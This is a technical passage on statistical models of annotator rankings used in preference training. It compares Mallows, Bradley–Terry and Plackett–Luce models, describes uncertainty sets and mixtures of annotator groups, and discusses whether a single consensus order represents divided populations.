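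Averages of this kind are useful for testing software. Klawitter and Drummond (2025) describe the standard check in *Bayesian Credible Sets for Phylogenetic Tree Topologies with Applications to Coverage Analysis*. The tester draws true values from the prior, simulates data from the model, and counts how often the credible sets contain the true values. In 100 runs, a 95% interval should contain the true value between 90 and 99 times. A program that passes computes the posterior correctly, but the check doesn't test whether real annotators behave like the simulated ones.

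### Confidence sets and the bootstrap

Some methods give confidence sets for ranks without assuming an MMS. The *csranks* package (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) starts from an estimated score for each item and builds simultaneous confidence intervals for all the differences between scores. An item can't rank above third if two others are significantly better than it, and it can't rank last if another is significantly worse.

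An analyst could use average ranks as the scores. In the example with 30 rankings, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.33, if the ranks vary about as much as they would in random rankings. Only the gap between B and C, 0.83, is significant at the 90% level. The confidence sets are ranks 1 to 3 for B, 2 to 4 for C, and 1 to 4 for A and D. They are wider than the credible intervals, partly because they are meant to hold for all four items at once and partly because the method doesn't use the MMS. They also rely on a normal approximation, which would be poor for three annotators.

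For choices of a single favourite, the package has an exact method that is valid for any number of annotators. It ranks the responses by the share of the population that would choose each one. If three annotators all choose A from four responses, the p-value for A against each rival is 1/8, which is too large to reject anything at the 10% level, so the 90% set for A's rank still includes every rank from 1 to 4. After correcting for multiple comparisons, it takes six unanimous votes to establish that A is first. The MMS needs fewer votes because it assumes a particular pattern of errors, and the analyst often assumes a value of θ as well.

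Chandra and Xie also guarantee coverage for small samples. They treat the data as determined by the true scores and unobserved noise with a known distribution. They take a region that contains the actual noise with 90% probability, and keep every ranking that is consistent with the data for at least one noise value in that region. The rankings they keep include the true one at least 90% of the time, even if some scores are almost equal. They work out the method for Plackett–Luce choices, among other cases, but not for the MMS.

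The bootstrap is simpler. An analyst draws N rankings with replacement from the N observed ones, recomputes the consensus, and repeats this many times. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) did this for a Mallows model with Kendall distance, fitted to 15,000 rankings of five models. All 1,000 resamples gave the same consensus order. With that much data, this is good evidence that sampling error did not determine the order.

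With small panels, the bootstrap can badly understate uncertainty. If three annotators give the same ranking, every resample contains that ranking three times, so the bootstrap shows no uncertainty. The MMS posterior at θ = 0.1 gives the same order a probability of only 0.25. Near-ties make the bootstrap unreliable even in larger samples, because a tiny change in the averages can move a response by a whole rank. Chandra and Xie cite work showing that the ordinary bootstrap fails for ranks for this reason, and that drawing fewer than N observations per resample can fix the problem in large samples.

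### Credible sets for longer lists

With nine responses and a few noisy annotators, the posterior can spread over thousands of orders. Klawitter and Drummond face a harder version of this problem with evolutionary trees. The usual method counts how often a sampler visits each tree and adds up the counts of the most frequent ones. When the posterior is very spread out, almost every sampled tree appears only once, and trees the sampler missed get a probability of zero. Klawitter and Drummond instead fit a simpler distribution to the samples, one that treats separate branches of a tree as independent, and use it to assign probabilities to the missed trees as well.

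The MMS doesn't need such an approximation for complete rankings, because the total distance T sorts the orders from most to least probable. An analyst can draw 10,000 orders from the posterior, compute T for each, and find the value that 90% of the draws do not exceed. The credible set is every order with a total distance up to that value, including orders that the sampler never visited. This also works when θ is unknown. The full list may be too long to read, but it is easy to check whether a particular order belongs to it.

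Bariletto, Ho and Rinaldo (2025), in *Conformalized Bayesian Inference, with Applications to Random Partition Models*, offer a more general method for posteriors whose probabilities are hard to compute. It needs only posterior samples and a measure of distance, such as the Spearman distance for rankings. The method splits the samples into two batches and scores each member of the second by how close it is to the members of the first. The credible region contains every value whose score is not among the lowest 10% or so. On average, the region holds at least 90% of the posterior probability, however few samples there are. Bariletto and colleagues call this "coverage", but they stress that it concerns only the posterior, which they take as given, so the region will be centred on the wrong order if the posterior is.

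### When annotators do not follow the model

All the credible sets above assume that annotators err as the MMS describes. Suppose instead that 100 annotators rank three responses, all put C last, and each independently prefers A to B with probability 0.51. The true order by average rank is A, B, C, but A and B are nearly tied.

If 51 annotators prefer A, the estimate of θ is 0.59 and the order A, B, C has a posterior probability of 0.91. The order B, A, C has the same probability if 51 prefer B. Any lead therefore produces a 90% credible set that contains only one order. B gets more votes than A in about 38% of such panels, so the 90% set contains the true order only 62% of the time.

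This happens because the model assumes that all neighbouring responses are equally hard to separate. Since everyone agrees about C, the model estimates that the annotators are consistent enough to rank A above B about 79% of the time if A were really better. A lead of two votes therefore counts as strong evidence. A check of the model's fit would reveal the problem, since the fitted model predicts that C is last in 78% of rankings, but the annotators put it last in all of them.

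The bootstrap handles this case much better. With 51 votes for A and 49 for B, A leads in 54% of resamples, B leads in 38%, and the rest are ties. The bootstrap doesn't assume anything about how agreement on C relates to agreement on A and B.

Neither method accounts for mistakes that annotators share. Suppose a fluent but false response misleads all the annotators in the same way on one prompt in five, so their rankings scatter around an order that places it too high. The MMS treats the annotators' errors as independent, so a larger panel concentrates the posterior on the wrong order. With large panels, the 90% sets would contain the true order on at most about 80% of prompts. The bootstrap would also fail to correct the mistake, because every resample would contain it.

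## How does the model compare with Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce, and does it fit human rankings?

The MMS is a Bradley–Terry model with evenly spaced scores, restricted to sets of comparisons that form a consistent ranking. The even spacing is a strong assumption, and there is little evidence on whether human rankings satisfy it.

### From Bradley–Terry to the MMS

Give response i the score −2θρ_i, so that neighbours in the consensus order have scores 2θ apart. The Bradley–Terry probability that i beats j is then

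P(i beats j) = exp(−2θρ_i) / (exp(−2θρ_i) + exp(−2θρ_j)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2θ(ρ_j − ρ_i))).

Suppose an annotator compares every pair independently with these probabilities, and the results happen to form a ranking r. Their joint probability is a product over all pairs. Each pair contributes the same denominator whichever response wins, so the denominators don't depend on r. In the numerator, response i contributes exp(−2θρ_i) once for every comparison it wins. A response with rank r_i beats the n − r_i responses below it, so the numerator is

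Π exp(−2θρ_i(n − r_i)) = exp(−2θn Σρ_i) × exp(2θ ρ·r).

The first factor is also the same for every ranking, so if the annotator starts again whenever the results contain a cycle, the probability of ending with r is proportional to exp(2θ ρ·r), which is the MMS. With four responses and θ = 0.1, 40% of attempts give a ranking, compared with 37.5% if the annotator tossed a coin for each pair.

Discarding the cycles changes the pairwise probabilities. The table shows these probabilities for the consensus A, B, C, D and θ = 0.1, with a Plackett–Luce model for comparison.

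| Result | Separate comparisons (Bradley–Terry) | Finished rankings (MMS) | Plackett–Luce, scores 1/3 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| A above B | 0.550 | 0.580 | 0.583 |
| A above C | 0.599 | 0.659 | 0.661 |
| A above D | 0.646 | 0.731 | 0.731 |

The MMS probabilities are higher than the logistic ones because surprising results are more likely to create a cycle. For example, if D beats A, there is a cycle whenever A beats B and B beats D, which is the more likely result of each comparison.

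An analyst who splits complete rankings into pairs, as the InstructGPT team did, and fits a Bradley–Terry model to them can overestimate θ. If the rankings come from an MMS with θ = 0.1, the estimated scores will be about 0.33 apart instead of 0.2, so a θ calculated from them will be about two thirds too high. *MallowsPO* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) also derives the MMS from logistic comparisons, and it builds a training objective on the logistic probabilities, which it calls "inconsistent". With only two responses, no cycle is possible, and the MMS, Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce are the same model.

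The same construction with unevenly spaced scores gives the Mallows–Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of r is proportional to exp(−Σ s_i r_i) for any scores s_i. *Modelling rankings in R* (2018) lists two software packages for it and distinguishes it from distance-based Mallows models because it estimates the worth of each item as well as their order. The MMS is the special case with equal gaps between scores, so fitting both models to the same rankings tests whether the gaps are equal.

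### Where the assumptions can fail

Equal gaps in quality are implausible for many sets of model outputs. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of open-ended prompts, generated 50 responses per prompt from each model and found that the responses were often similar or repetitive. Near-copies differ little in quality, while a response in the wrong language may be far worse than all the others.

Suppose A, B and C are equally good and D is plainly bad, so every annotator puts D last and orders the other three at random. The best-fitting MMS has θ = 0.24. It predicts that D will be last in only 57% of rankings, and that whichever good response its consensus ranking places first will beat the one it places second 66% of the time. It therefore gives too little probability to D being last and too much to one particular order of the other three. A Plackett–Luce model can reproduce the data almost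 exactly by giving A, B and C equal scores and D a very low one. The geometric mean of the probabilities it assigns to the observed rankings is 0.167, compared with 0.077 for the MMS.

The MMS also assumes the same amount of noise at the top and bottom of a ranking. Reversing every ranking along with the consensus doesn't change the probabilities. Under the model, annotators therefore put the best response first as often as they put the worst one last, which is 40% of the time for four responses at θ = 0.1. This symmetry would not hold if annotators chose a favourite carefully and then ordered the rest in a hurry, or if they all spotted the same bad response but had different tastes in good ones.

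The model also cannot make one kind of mistake more common than another when both put the ranking at the same distance from the consensus. If the consensus is A, B, C, D, the rankings C, A, B, D and A, C, D, B are both at distance 6. An annotator produces the first by moving C to the top and the second by moving B to the bottom. The model gives both rankings the same probability, though annotators may well overrate a fluent but mediocre response more often than they reject a good one.

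Finally, Vitelli and colleagues assume that annotators' rankings are independent once ρ and θ are known, and that one θ applies to everybody. A shared liking for long responses violates independence. Unequal care violates the second assumption. If annotator j has a personal concentration θ_j, the most probable consensus sorts the responses by a weighted average rank,

Σ θ_j r_j / Σ θ_j.

Suppose a careful annotator with θ = 0.6 ranks four responses in the order A, B, C, D, and two careless annotators with θ = 0.1 both rank them B, A, C, D. B comes first by unweighted average rank, with 1.33 against 1.67 for A. If each annotator's ranks are weighted by θ, A comes first, with 1.25 against 1.75 for B. To estimate these weights, an analyst needs each annotator's rankings on many prompts.

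Concentration probably varies between prompts as well. Chen and colleagues point out that people agree more readily on the answer to a sum than on the best American city to live in. They estimate this variation from a language model's uncertainty about its next words, which is not direct evidence about annotators. But if agreement does vary this way, a single θ estimated across many prompts, as small panels require, would be too low for factual questions and too high for questions of taste.

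### What Plackett–Luce assumes instead

The Plackett–Luce model lets the gaps between responses differ, but it needs more parameters. For each prompt with n responses, it has n − 1 free scores, while the MMS has an order and one number. With three annotators and nine responses, fitting Plackett–Luce means estimating eight scores from three rankings.

Plackett–Luce also assumes that annotators choose from the top down, so it treats the two ends of a ranking differently. With scores 1/3 apart, its pairwise probabilities for four responses are almost the same as those of the MMS at θ = 0.1 (see the table above). But it puts A first with probability 0.385 and D last with probability 0.435, while both are 0.403 in the MMS. This difference is so small that telling the models apart by how often D comes last would take nearly a thousand rankings of the same four responses. In practice, unequal gaps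 matter much more when choosing between the models.

At each stage of a Plackett–Luce ranking, the relative chances of two responses don't depend on which others are available. Li, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) note in *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* that, as a result, the ranking probabilities are the same whether an annotator ranks only a subset or ranks everything and then drops some items. The MMS lacks this property, which is why it changes form when annotators see different subsets.

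The property is less desirable when responses are near-copies. Suppose annotators split evenly between A and B, and a developer adds A′, which is almost identical to A. If annotators are choosing between two kinds of answer, B should keep half of the first choices. But every pair is tied, so Plackett–Luce gives each response a third. The MMS makes the same prediction, because fitting it to such rankings gives θ = 0.

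### Fits to human rankings

The most direct comparison uses a well-known dataset in which 130 students at the University of Illinois ranked seven sports. Crispino and colleagues fitted mixtures with one to five groups to these rankings, using four Mallows models and Plackett–Luce. They compared the fitted models by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which is minus twice the log-likelihood plus a penalty of log N for each parameter. A lower BIC is better.

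| Model | Groups chosen | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| Mallows, Spearman distance (MMS) | 2 | 2144.5 |
| Mallows, Kendall distance | 2 | 2155.1 |
| Mallows, Cayley distance | 2 | 2190.2 |
| Plackett–Luce | 2 | 2195.5 |
| Mallows, Hamming distance | 1 | 2206.4 |

The MMS has the best score, but its advantage over the Kendall mixture is small. The two models have the same number of parameters, so the difference of 10.6 in their scores comes entirely from the likelihood. Across 130 students, this means the MMS gave a typical ranking about 4% more probability than the Kendall mixture did.

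The two-group MMS beats the two-group Plackett–Luce mixture mainly because it has fewer parameters, but how much of the 51.0-point gap this explains depends on how one counts them. The Plackett–Luce mixture has 13 parameters, with six free scores for each group and one group share. The MMS has three if the consensus orders don't count because they are not continuous quantities. The penalties would then differ by 48.7 points, and the two models would fit about equally well. If each consensus order counts as one parameter, the penalty still explains 39 points of the gap.

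None of these scores shows that a model fits well in absolute terms. A model in which all 5,040 rankings are equally likely has no parameters and a BIC of 2 × 130 × log 5,040, or 2216.5. The MMS mixture's BIC is only 72 points lower, and the Hamming model's is barely lower.

Crispino and colleagues also report that the MMS tends to overfit by adding groups, so in their simulations they chose the number of groups where BIC stops falling steeply rather than where it is lowest. Uneven gaps could cause the same problem in real data. If annotators agree on everything except the order of A and B, two tightly concentrated groups, one for each order, will fit better than one group, even if every annotator is undecided between A and B.

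Alimohammadi and Asgari estimated the power to which their model raises the rank differences, which is 2 in the MMS. For expert rankings of ten American college teams, they estimated 1.10 in basketball and 0.44 in football. For 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, they estimated 0.76. With a power of 2, moving an item five places adds 25 times as much to the distance as moving it one place. With a power of 1.10 it adds about six times as much, and with 0.76 about three. By these estimates, large misplacements are far more common than the MMS predicts.

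The sushi results are weak evidence, however. The estimated power had a standard deviation of 0.38 across 25 random splits of the data, although each split used 4,000 of the same 5,000 rankings. The fitted models also predicted held-out rankings little better than chance, if at all. The learned-distance model ordered 51.6% of pairs correctly, the Kendall model 51.1% and Plackett–Luce 48.2%. Because the splits were random, a correctly fitted model should not consistently do worse than chance, so the Plackett–Luce result may reflect a fault in the analysis, such as confusing rankings with orderings. The basketball estimate is more stable, and the learned-distance model ordered 59.9% of those pairs correctly, against 56.4% for Kendall. But the basketball rankings span two seasons in which the teams' form changed, so large departures from a single consensus are expected.

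In a third comparison, Li and colleagues reanalysed the 1,380 often contradictory choices between synthetic sounds described earlier. They proposed a model whose consensus is a partial order, which can leave two items unordered, and used WAIC, an estimate of how well a model would predict new data (lower is better), to compare it with mixtures of the two classical models. Their model did best, scoring 1593.5, against 2046.7 for the Plackett–Luce mixture and 3182.5 for the Mallows mixture.

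Random guessing would score 2 × 1,380 × log 2, or 1913.1, so both mixtures did worse than guessing. A Mallows model can always match guessing by setting θ to zero, so the score of 3182.5 reflects how the baseline was fitted or scored and is weak evidence about whether listeners' preferences follow a Mallows model. The partial orders are more informative. Several groups of listeners had a broad top layer of sounds with no clear order among them and a few sounds that were clearly worse. If people judge written responses in the same way, a model that assumes equal gaps between ranks describes their preferences poorly.

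### Rankings of language models

No study appears to have fitted the MMS to human rankings of language-model responses. Chen and colleagues derive training objectives from Mallows models, as do Tang and Feng, who use yet another distance. Both groups evaluate the resulting language models, which does not test whether annotators' rankings follow the assumed distribution.

The nearest case is *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, the 2026 study that fitted a Kendall Mallows model to 15,000 rankings. Sortition means choosing a panel by lottery, here with quotas that match the US population. The study compared five versions of Llama-3.1-8B:

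- the base model, without preference training
- one trained on all the human preferences in the PRISM dataset
- one trained on PRISM's own US-representative subset
- one trained only on the preferences of a panel of 145 people drawn by lottery
- one trained on all the preferences, weighted by each person's chance of being drawn

People supplied the training preferences, but another language model, GPT-5.2, ranked the five models' answers. It ranked the answers to each of 3,000 questions five times, with the order of presentation shuffled. The rankings are therefore not direct evidence about human annotators.

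They do show how a Mallows model can fit poorly. The fitted consensus ranking was lottery panel, US subset, weighted, all preferences, base, with a Kendall concentration of 0.219. The table compares the observed gaps in average rank with those implied by the published parameters.

| Neighbours in the consensus | Observed gap | Kendall Mallows | Plackett–Luce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery panel and US subset | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
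| US subset and weighted | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Weighted and all preferences | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| All preferences and base | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.73 |

An MMS fitted to the same average ranks has θ of about 0.04 and also predicts that every gap is about 0.21. Neither Mallows model can represent the observed pattern of one clear winner, three models close together and one clear loser. Plackett–Luce reproduces the pattern but exaggerates the last gap, so a model with free gaps can still be wrong about the noise. The study's confidence intervals for average ranks, about ±0.02, are too narrow because they treat five rankings of the same answers as independent, but even intervals twice as wide would not explain these differences.

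The example also shows that pooling different prompts around one consensus overstates annotator noise. GPT-5.2's repeated rankings of the same answers had an average Kendall correlation of 0.776, so they disagreed on about one pair in ten. In the fitted Mallows model, a ranking disagrees with the overall consensus on about four pairs in ten. Most of that disagreement arises because different models gave the best answers to different questions.

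### How to test the fit

A held-out test asks whether the model can predict an annotator it has not seen:

1. For each prompt, set aside one annotator's complete ranking.
2. Compute the posterior over consensus orders from the other annotators, with θ estimated from other prompts.
3. Find the probability of the hidden ranking by averaging its MMS probability over that posterior.
4. Average the logarithm of this probability over many prompts, and repeat with the rival models.

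Suppose the only other annotator ranked four responses A, B, C, D, and θ is 0.35. The model gives the hidden annotator a 15% chance of the same ranking and a 0.18% chance of the exact reverse, while random guessing gives every ranking a 4.2% chance. The log probabilities are −1.87, −6.31 and −3.18, so one reversed ranking cancels the gain over random guessing from more than two exact matches. The comparison should include random guessing as well as Plackett–Luce and Mallows–Bradley–Terry, because a model can predict better than the other models and still do worse than chance.

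A posterior predictive check tests whether the model reproduces particular features of the observed rankings, such as the gaps between average ranks or the share of annotators who put the same response last. The analyst repeatedly draws ρ and θ from the posterior, simulates a new panel of the same size, and computes each feature. If the model fits a feature well, its observed value should be typical of the simulated ones.

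In the earlier example with one plainly bad response, the fitted MMS puts D last 57% of the time. Under the model, the chance that 20 annotators all put D last is about one in 80,000. With three annotators the chance is 18%, which is too high to suggest a poor fit. An analyst with small panels therefore has to combine results from many prompts. These checks also tend to be lenient, because they test the model on the same rankings used to fit it.

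The symmetry of the MMS gives a simpler test that needs only two annotators per prompt and no estimate of θ. Two annotators should agree on the best response as often as on the worst, whatever the consensus and even if θ differs between prompts. If they agree on the worst response much more often, the MMS is wrong, and so is the Kendall model, which has the same symmetry. If they agree on each about half the time, and the two kinds of agreement are independent, about 800 prompts would be enough to detect a difference of five percentage points.

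First choices allow a further check, because a single θ determines how they divide among the responses. If 40% of annotators choose the best of four responses, for example, the other three must have the shares already calculated for θ = 0.1. The Community Alignment dataset would suit this check because it has many first choices per prompt. Sorting each prompt's responses by votes would exaggerate the differences between them, so a fair comparison would require sorting the simulated data the same way.

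An analyst can test whether annotators are equally reliable by measuring the average distance between each annotator's rankings and the consensus of the others. If these averages vary more than they do in simulations where all annotators share the same θ, some annotators are more reliable than others.

All these tests need unfiltered data, and most need several complete rankings of the same responses. Such data are scarce. *Artificial Hivemind* has 25 human ratings for each of 15 responses to 50 prompts, far more than most preference datasets. But the ratings run only from 1 to 5, so an annotator who rated all 15 responses would give many of them the same score, and the MMS does not allow ties.

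## What does the consensus mean when annotators want different things?

Suppose 60% of a population rank four responses A, B, C, D and the other 40% rank them D, C, B, A. Nobody makes mistakes, and each person would repeat their own ranking if asked again. The average ranks are 2.2 for A, 2.4 for B, 2.6 for C and 2.8 for D, so the Borda order is the majority's order. The average Spearman distance from this order is 0.4 × 20 = 8, which gives an estimated θ of about 0.06.

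With 200 annotators in these proportions and θ = 0.06, the posterior odds of A, B, C, D over B, A, C, D are exp(2 × 0.06 × 200 × 0.2), or about 120 to 1. The majority's order has a posterior probability of 0.98, so it is the only order in the 95% credible set. With 1,000 annotators, the odds rise above 20 billion to 1, although 40% of the population still consider A the worst response.

A credible set measures uncertainty about the centre of the population's rankings, not how widely opinions spread around that centre. Only θ describes the spread, and only roughly, because its estimate depends on a single number, the average distance from the consensus. Careless annotators who all prefer the order A, B, C, D would also give θ = 0.06 if their rankings had an average distance of 8 from it. Taking more care would bring their rankings closer together, but it would not reduce the disagreement in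 the divided population. An even split between opposite orders gives θ = 0, the same value as random clicking.

With a large panel, checking the model's fit would reveal the split. Under the model with θ = 0.06, 7% of annotators would give the consensus ranking and 2% would give its reverse. The other 91% would be spread over the remaining 22 rankings, which nobody in the divided population holds.

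*Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) found such a split in an experiment on snack choices, in which people answered the same two questions ten times each. Nine people always answered as if they ranked Fruit Snacks first, 3 Musketeers second and M&M's third, and six always answered as if they held the reverse ranking.

### Mixtures of Mallows models

A mixture gives each of G groups its own consensus order ρ_g, concentration θ_g and share of the population ω_g. The probability of a ranking is

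P(r) = Σ_g ω_g exp(−θ_g d(r, ρ_g)) / Z(θ_g).

Nobody records which group an annotator belongs to, so Crispino and colleagues estimate the groups with an EM algorithm:

1. Choose starting values for the shares, consensus orders and concentrations.
2. For each annotator, compute the probability of belonging to each group. This is ω_g times the probability of the annotator's ranking in group g, divided by the sum of these products over all groups.
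3. Set each group's share to the average of its membership probabilities.
4. Estimate each group's ρ_g and θ_g as for a single consensus, but weight every annotator's ranking by the probability that the annotator belongs to the group.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose the two current groups have the consensus orders A, B, C, D, with a share of 0.6, and D, C, B, A, with a share of 0.4, both with θ = 0.35. An annotator who ranks the responses B, A, C, D has a probability above 0.99 of belonging to the larger group. For an annotator who ranks them C, B, A, D, the probability is 0.86. The ranking C, A, D, B is at distance 10 from both consensus orders, so the probability stays at 0.6.

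The students' sports rankings described earlier split in nearly the same proportions as the example. In the fitted mixture, a group with a share of 0.61 prefers individual sports and a group with a share of 0.39 prefers team sports. Both groups put cycling in the middle. The estimated concentrations are 0.039 and 0.118, so members of the smaller group agree more with each other.

Crispino and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated mixtures of two, three or four groups, with 2,000 rankings of 25 items in each dataset. When the groups were well separated, the algorithm put at most 0.02% of rankings in the wrong group. That share rose to 1.2–1.6% at medium separation and 10–13.5% at low separation. The algorithm found the correct number of groups in at least 96% of datasets in every setting.

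They also applied a four-group mixture to 64 patients with four types of childhood tumour, after ranking 60 genes by their activity in each patient. The mixture matched the true tumour type for 63 of them. This is useful evidence because the true groups were known, but the task was easier than finding groups of annotators because the analysis set the number of groups to four and used the genes that differed most across the patients.

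### Choosing the number of groups

Adding groups always allows a closer fit, so the likelihood alone can't determine how many to use. Crispino and colleagues consider where BIC stops falling steeply, how large and distinct the groups are, and what is already known about the population.

A survey of reading habits in the Italian town of Latina illustrates the method. In 2019, 507 people ranked their five favourite genres out of 11. BIC fell markedly as the number of groups rose to three, and fits with five or more groups always included one of negligible size.

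| Share | θ | Top of the consensus order | Bottom of the consensus order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 0.054 | Novels, classics, thrillers, essays | Horror, teenage fiction |
| 0.33 | 0.048 | Novels, fantasy, classics, thrillers | Humour, essays |
| 0.23 | 0.036 | Fantasy, thrillers, horror, comics | Essays, poetry |

The largest group was mainly people aged 20 or over who read a lot and had a master's degree or doctorate. The smallest group was mostly teenagers, with a higher proportion of males. The model used none of these characteristics, so the associations are good evidence that the groups reflect real differences in taste. But opinions still vary widely within each group, with a θ of about 0.05, which corresponds to a Gaussian with a standard deviation of roughly three ranks.

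The Dirichlet process mixture in *Bayesian nonparametric Mallows model for clustering preference data*, published in June 2026, estimates the number of groups along with the other unknowns. Its sampler repeatedly removes one annotator from their group and reassigns them. The weight for joining an existing group is the number of other annotators in it times the probability of the annotator's ranking in that group. The weight for starting a new group is ψ/n!, where ψ is a constant the analyst chooses. The factor is 1/n! because averaging over all possible consensus orders makes every ranking equally likely.

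Suppose 12 other annotators form one group with the order A, B, C, D, with θ = 0.35 and ψ = 1. An annotator who ranks the responses D, C, B, A starts a new group with probability 0.93, while one who ranks them B, A, C, D does so with probability 0.02. If ψ is 0.025 instead, the probability for the annotator who ranks them D, C, B, A falls to 0.25.

Groups appear and disappear as the sampler runs, so their labels have no fixed meaning. The analysis therefore records how often each pair of annotators shares a group and uses these frequencies to produce a single grouping.

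The paper compared the Dirichlet process mixture with ordinary mixtures in simulations with 100 annotators, 30 items and three true groups. The number of groups in the ordinary mixtures was chosen by looking for a bend in a plot of within-group distances. The Dirichlet process mixture found three groups in 28 of 30 datasets of top-k lists and 26 of 30 datasets of pairwise choices, while the ordinary mixtures found three in 17 and 10. Part of this gap comes from the plots, which showed no clear bend in a quarter of the datasets.

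The choice of ψ matters more in the paper's application to film ratings by 206 people. The plots for ordinary mixtures could support two, six or eight groups, but the Dirichlet process version gave two groups a posterior probability of about 98%. The analysis set ψ to 0.007, which gives a single group a prior probability of 96%, so the data clearly support a split. The evidence against more than two groups is weaker, because the prior strongly penalizes each additional group.

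### Finding groups among the annotators of language models

A mixture model can't find groups from the few rankings that a prompt usually receives. If three annotators give three different rankings, a model that puts each annotator in a separate group fits at least as well as any single consensus. Three identical rankings don't show that the population agrees either, because three annotators drawn from the 60/40 population all give the same ranking 28% of the time. The minority's order wins in 35% of all three-annotator panels drawn from that population.

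Even if an analyst knew each group's order, a single short ranking might not show which group an annotator belongs to. Suppose one group's order is A, B, C, D and the other's is B, A, C, D, with θ = 0.35 in both. Only the order of A and B is informative, and annotators reverse their own group's order of the two 29% of the time, so the analyst would misclassify 29% of annotators.

Following annotators across prompts largely solves this problem. Suppose one group always prefers the shorter of the two best responses and the other always prefers the longer one. If the analyst assigns each annotator to the group that matches most of their rankings, the error falls to about 8% with ten prompts and 2% with 20. The likelihood for one annotator is then

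Σ_g ω_g Π_p P(r_p | ρ_gp, θ_g),

where the product runs over the prompts p that the annotator ranked and ρ_gp is group g's consensus for prompt p. The dataset must record who made each ranking, and the same people must rank many prompts.

This shows which annotators belong in the same group, but it doesn't provide more rankings of any one prompt. With five annotators per prompt and two groups, each group's order is estimated from two or three rankings. An analyst can reduce this problem by modelling what the groups value instead of estimating each order separately. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimates how much weight each user gives to a response's judged accuracy. In a version with three classes of users, 35% give accuracy almost no weight, 48% give it about a fifth of the average weight and 17% give it 5.3 times the average. Letting the weight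 vary across users improved predictions of held-out choices. The data could not distinguish users who ignore accuracy from users who mildly prefer less accurate answers.

### How much disagreement is stable?

Modelling groups of annotators is worthwhile only if the differences between annotators persist. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous pairwise choices can't show whether they do. If 60% of choices favour A over B, it could be that 60% of people always choose A, or that each person chooses A 60% of the time. It could also be that many people have no preference and pick at random because the form requires an answer.

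In both of the first two cases, two different people disagree 48% of the time. The same person asked twice never disagrees with themselves in the first case, but does so 48% of the time in the second. The share of disagreement that is stable is therefore

1 − (rate at which people contradict themselves) / (rate at which different people disagree).

If annotators disagree with each other on 30% of pairs and with their own earlier choices on 20%, a third of the disagreement between them is stable. Saravanan and colleagues also recommend offering a "no preference" option, because repeated choices do not show which annotators have no preference. They tested their estimates only on synthetic data. Estimating the stable share for one prompt takes many repeated judgements, but estimating the average across prompts takes only a few per prompt.

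In the repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people contradicted themselves on 32% of pairs. Two people drawn at random from any population disagree on at most half of pairs on average, so the stable share for this task could be no more than about 36%. This limit is rough, because with only 75 comparisons, sampling error alone could put it anywhere from 15% to 57%. People chose the same side again for 74% of the pairs in which they had first called one response much better, but for only 59% of the "slightly better" ones.

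Other evidence points to a lot of error. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, annotators gave scores at least 15 points apart to 20% of the near-identical pairs in PRISM and 36% of the similar pairs in PluriHarms. One annotator scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Some of this is inconsistent use of the scale, which wouldn't affect a ranking. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that annotators who went back and forth between two responses while reading were more likely to disagree with others, which suggests indecision too.

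Annotators' errors can shift the consensus instead of canceling out. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale, and removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the association between inconsistency and lower harm ratings may be a ceiling effect, since someone who rates nearly everything as very harmful has little room to be inconsistent.

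Stable differences between annotators can look larger in studies of ratings than they would in rankings. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) recommends hierarchical models that divide disagreement into item difficulty, stable annotator tendencies and a remainder. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) similarly divided the variation in three people's ratings of emojis that language models had chosen for sentences. Differences in the annotators' overall generosity accounted for 29% of the variance attributed to random factors, and differences in how generously they rated the emojis for particular sentences accounted for another 23%. Both would cancel out if each person ranked the models' outputs for the same sentence. The annotators also disagreed about which outputs were better, and this affected how the models ranked. One model came third when all three annotators were included, but first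 when one was left out and last when another was.

Stable disagreement is most plausible where people apply different principles. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) attributes experts' disagreement about responses on mental health to different clinical philosophies, which averaging can't resolve. But people with the same values can also disagree consistently if they interpret the criteria differently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* notes that one annotator may consistently read "helpful" as "informative" and another as "emotionally supportive". Both would give consistent answers if asked again, but clearer instructions might lead them to agree.

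Most of the disagreement over close everyday comparisons is probably error, though the direct evidence comes from very few people. A single consensus order is much harder to defend for questions of value or professional doctrine.

### The dispute over a single order

A single order is useful in practice because a shared model that has no information about its user must still give one answer, so its developer needs some way to rank the possible answers. The Borda order uses every position in every ranking, including the minority's, and no other order has a smaller average Spearman distance from the annotators' rankings.

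Critics reply that choosing one order hides legitimate alternatives. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that even methods designed for diversity fall short if they end by selecting one of several acceptable targets. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give the example of a college admissions assistant whose users mostly have high incomes and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training therefore makes the assistant mention the grant less, which benefits the majority slightly but does much greater harm to the students who depend on it.

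Bradley–Terry reward models have the same problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is. They prove that a Bradley–Terry model trained on data with hidden context orders responses by their Borda count, which is a response's average probability of beating another response. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a reward function that can take any form.

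With complete rankings, this is also the order that the MMS estimates. A response's rank is one plus the number of responses above it, so its average rank is

1 + Σ_j P(j above i) = n − Σ_j P(i above j).

A lower average rank therefore means a higher Borda count. In the 60/40 example, both models rank the responses A, B, C, D, so replacing one with the other does not help the minority.

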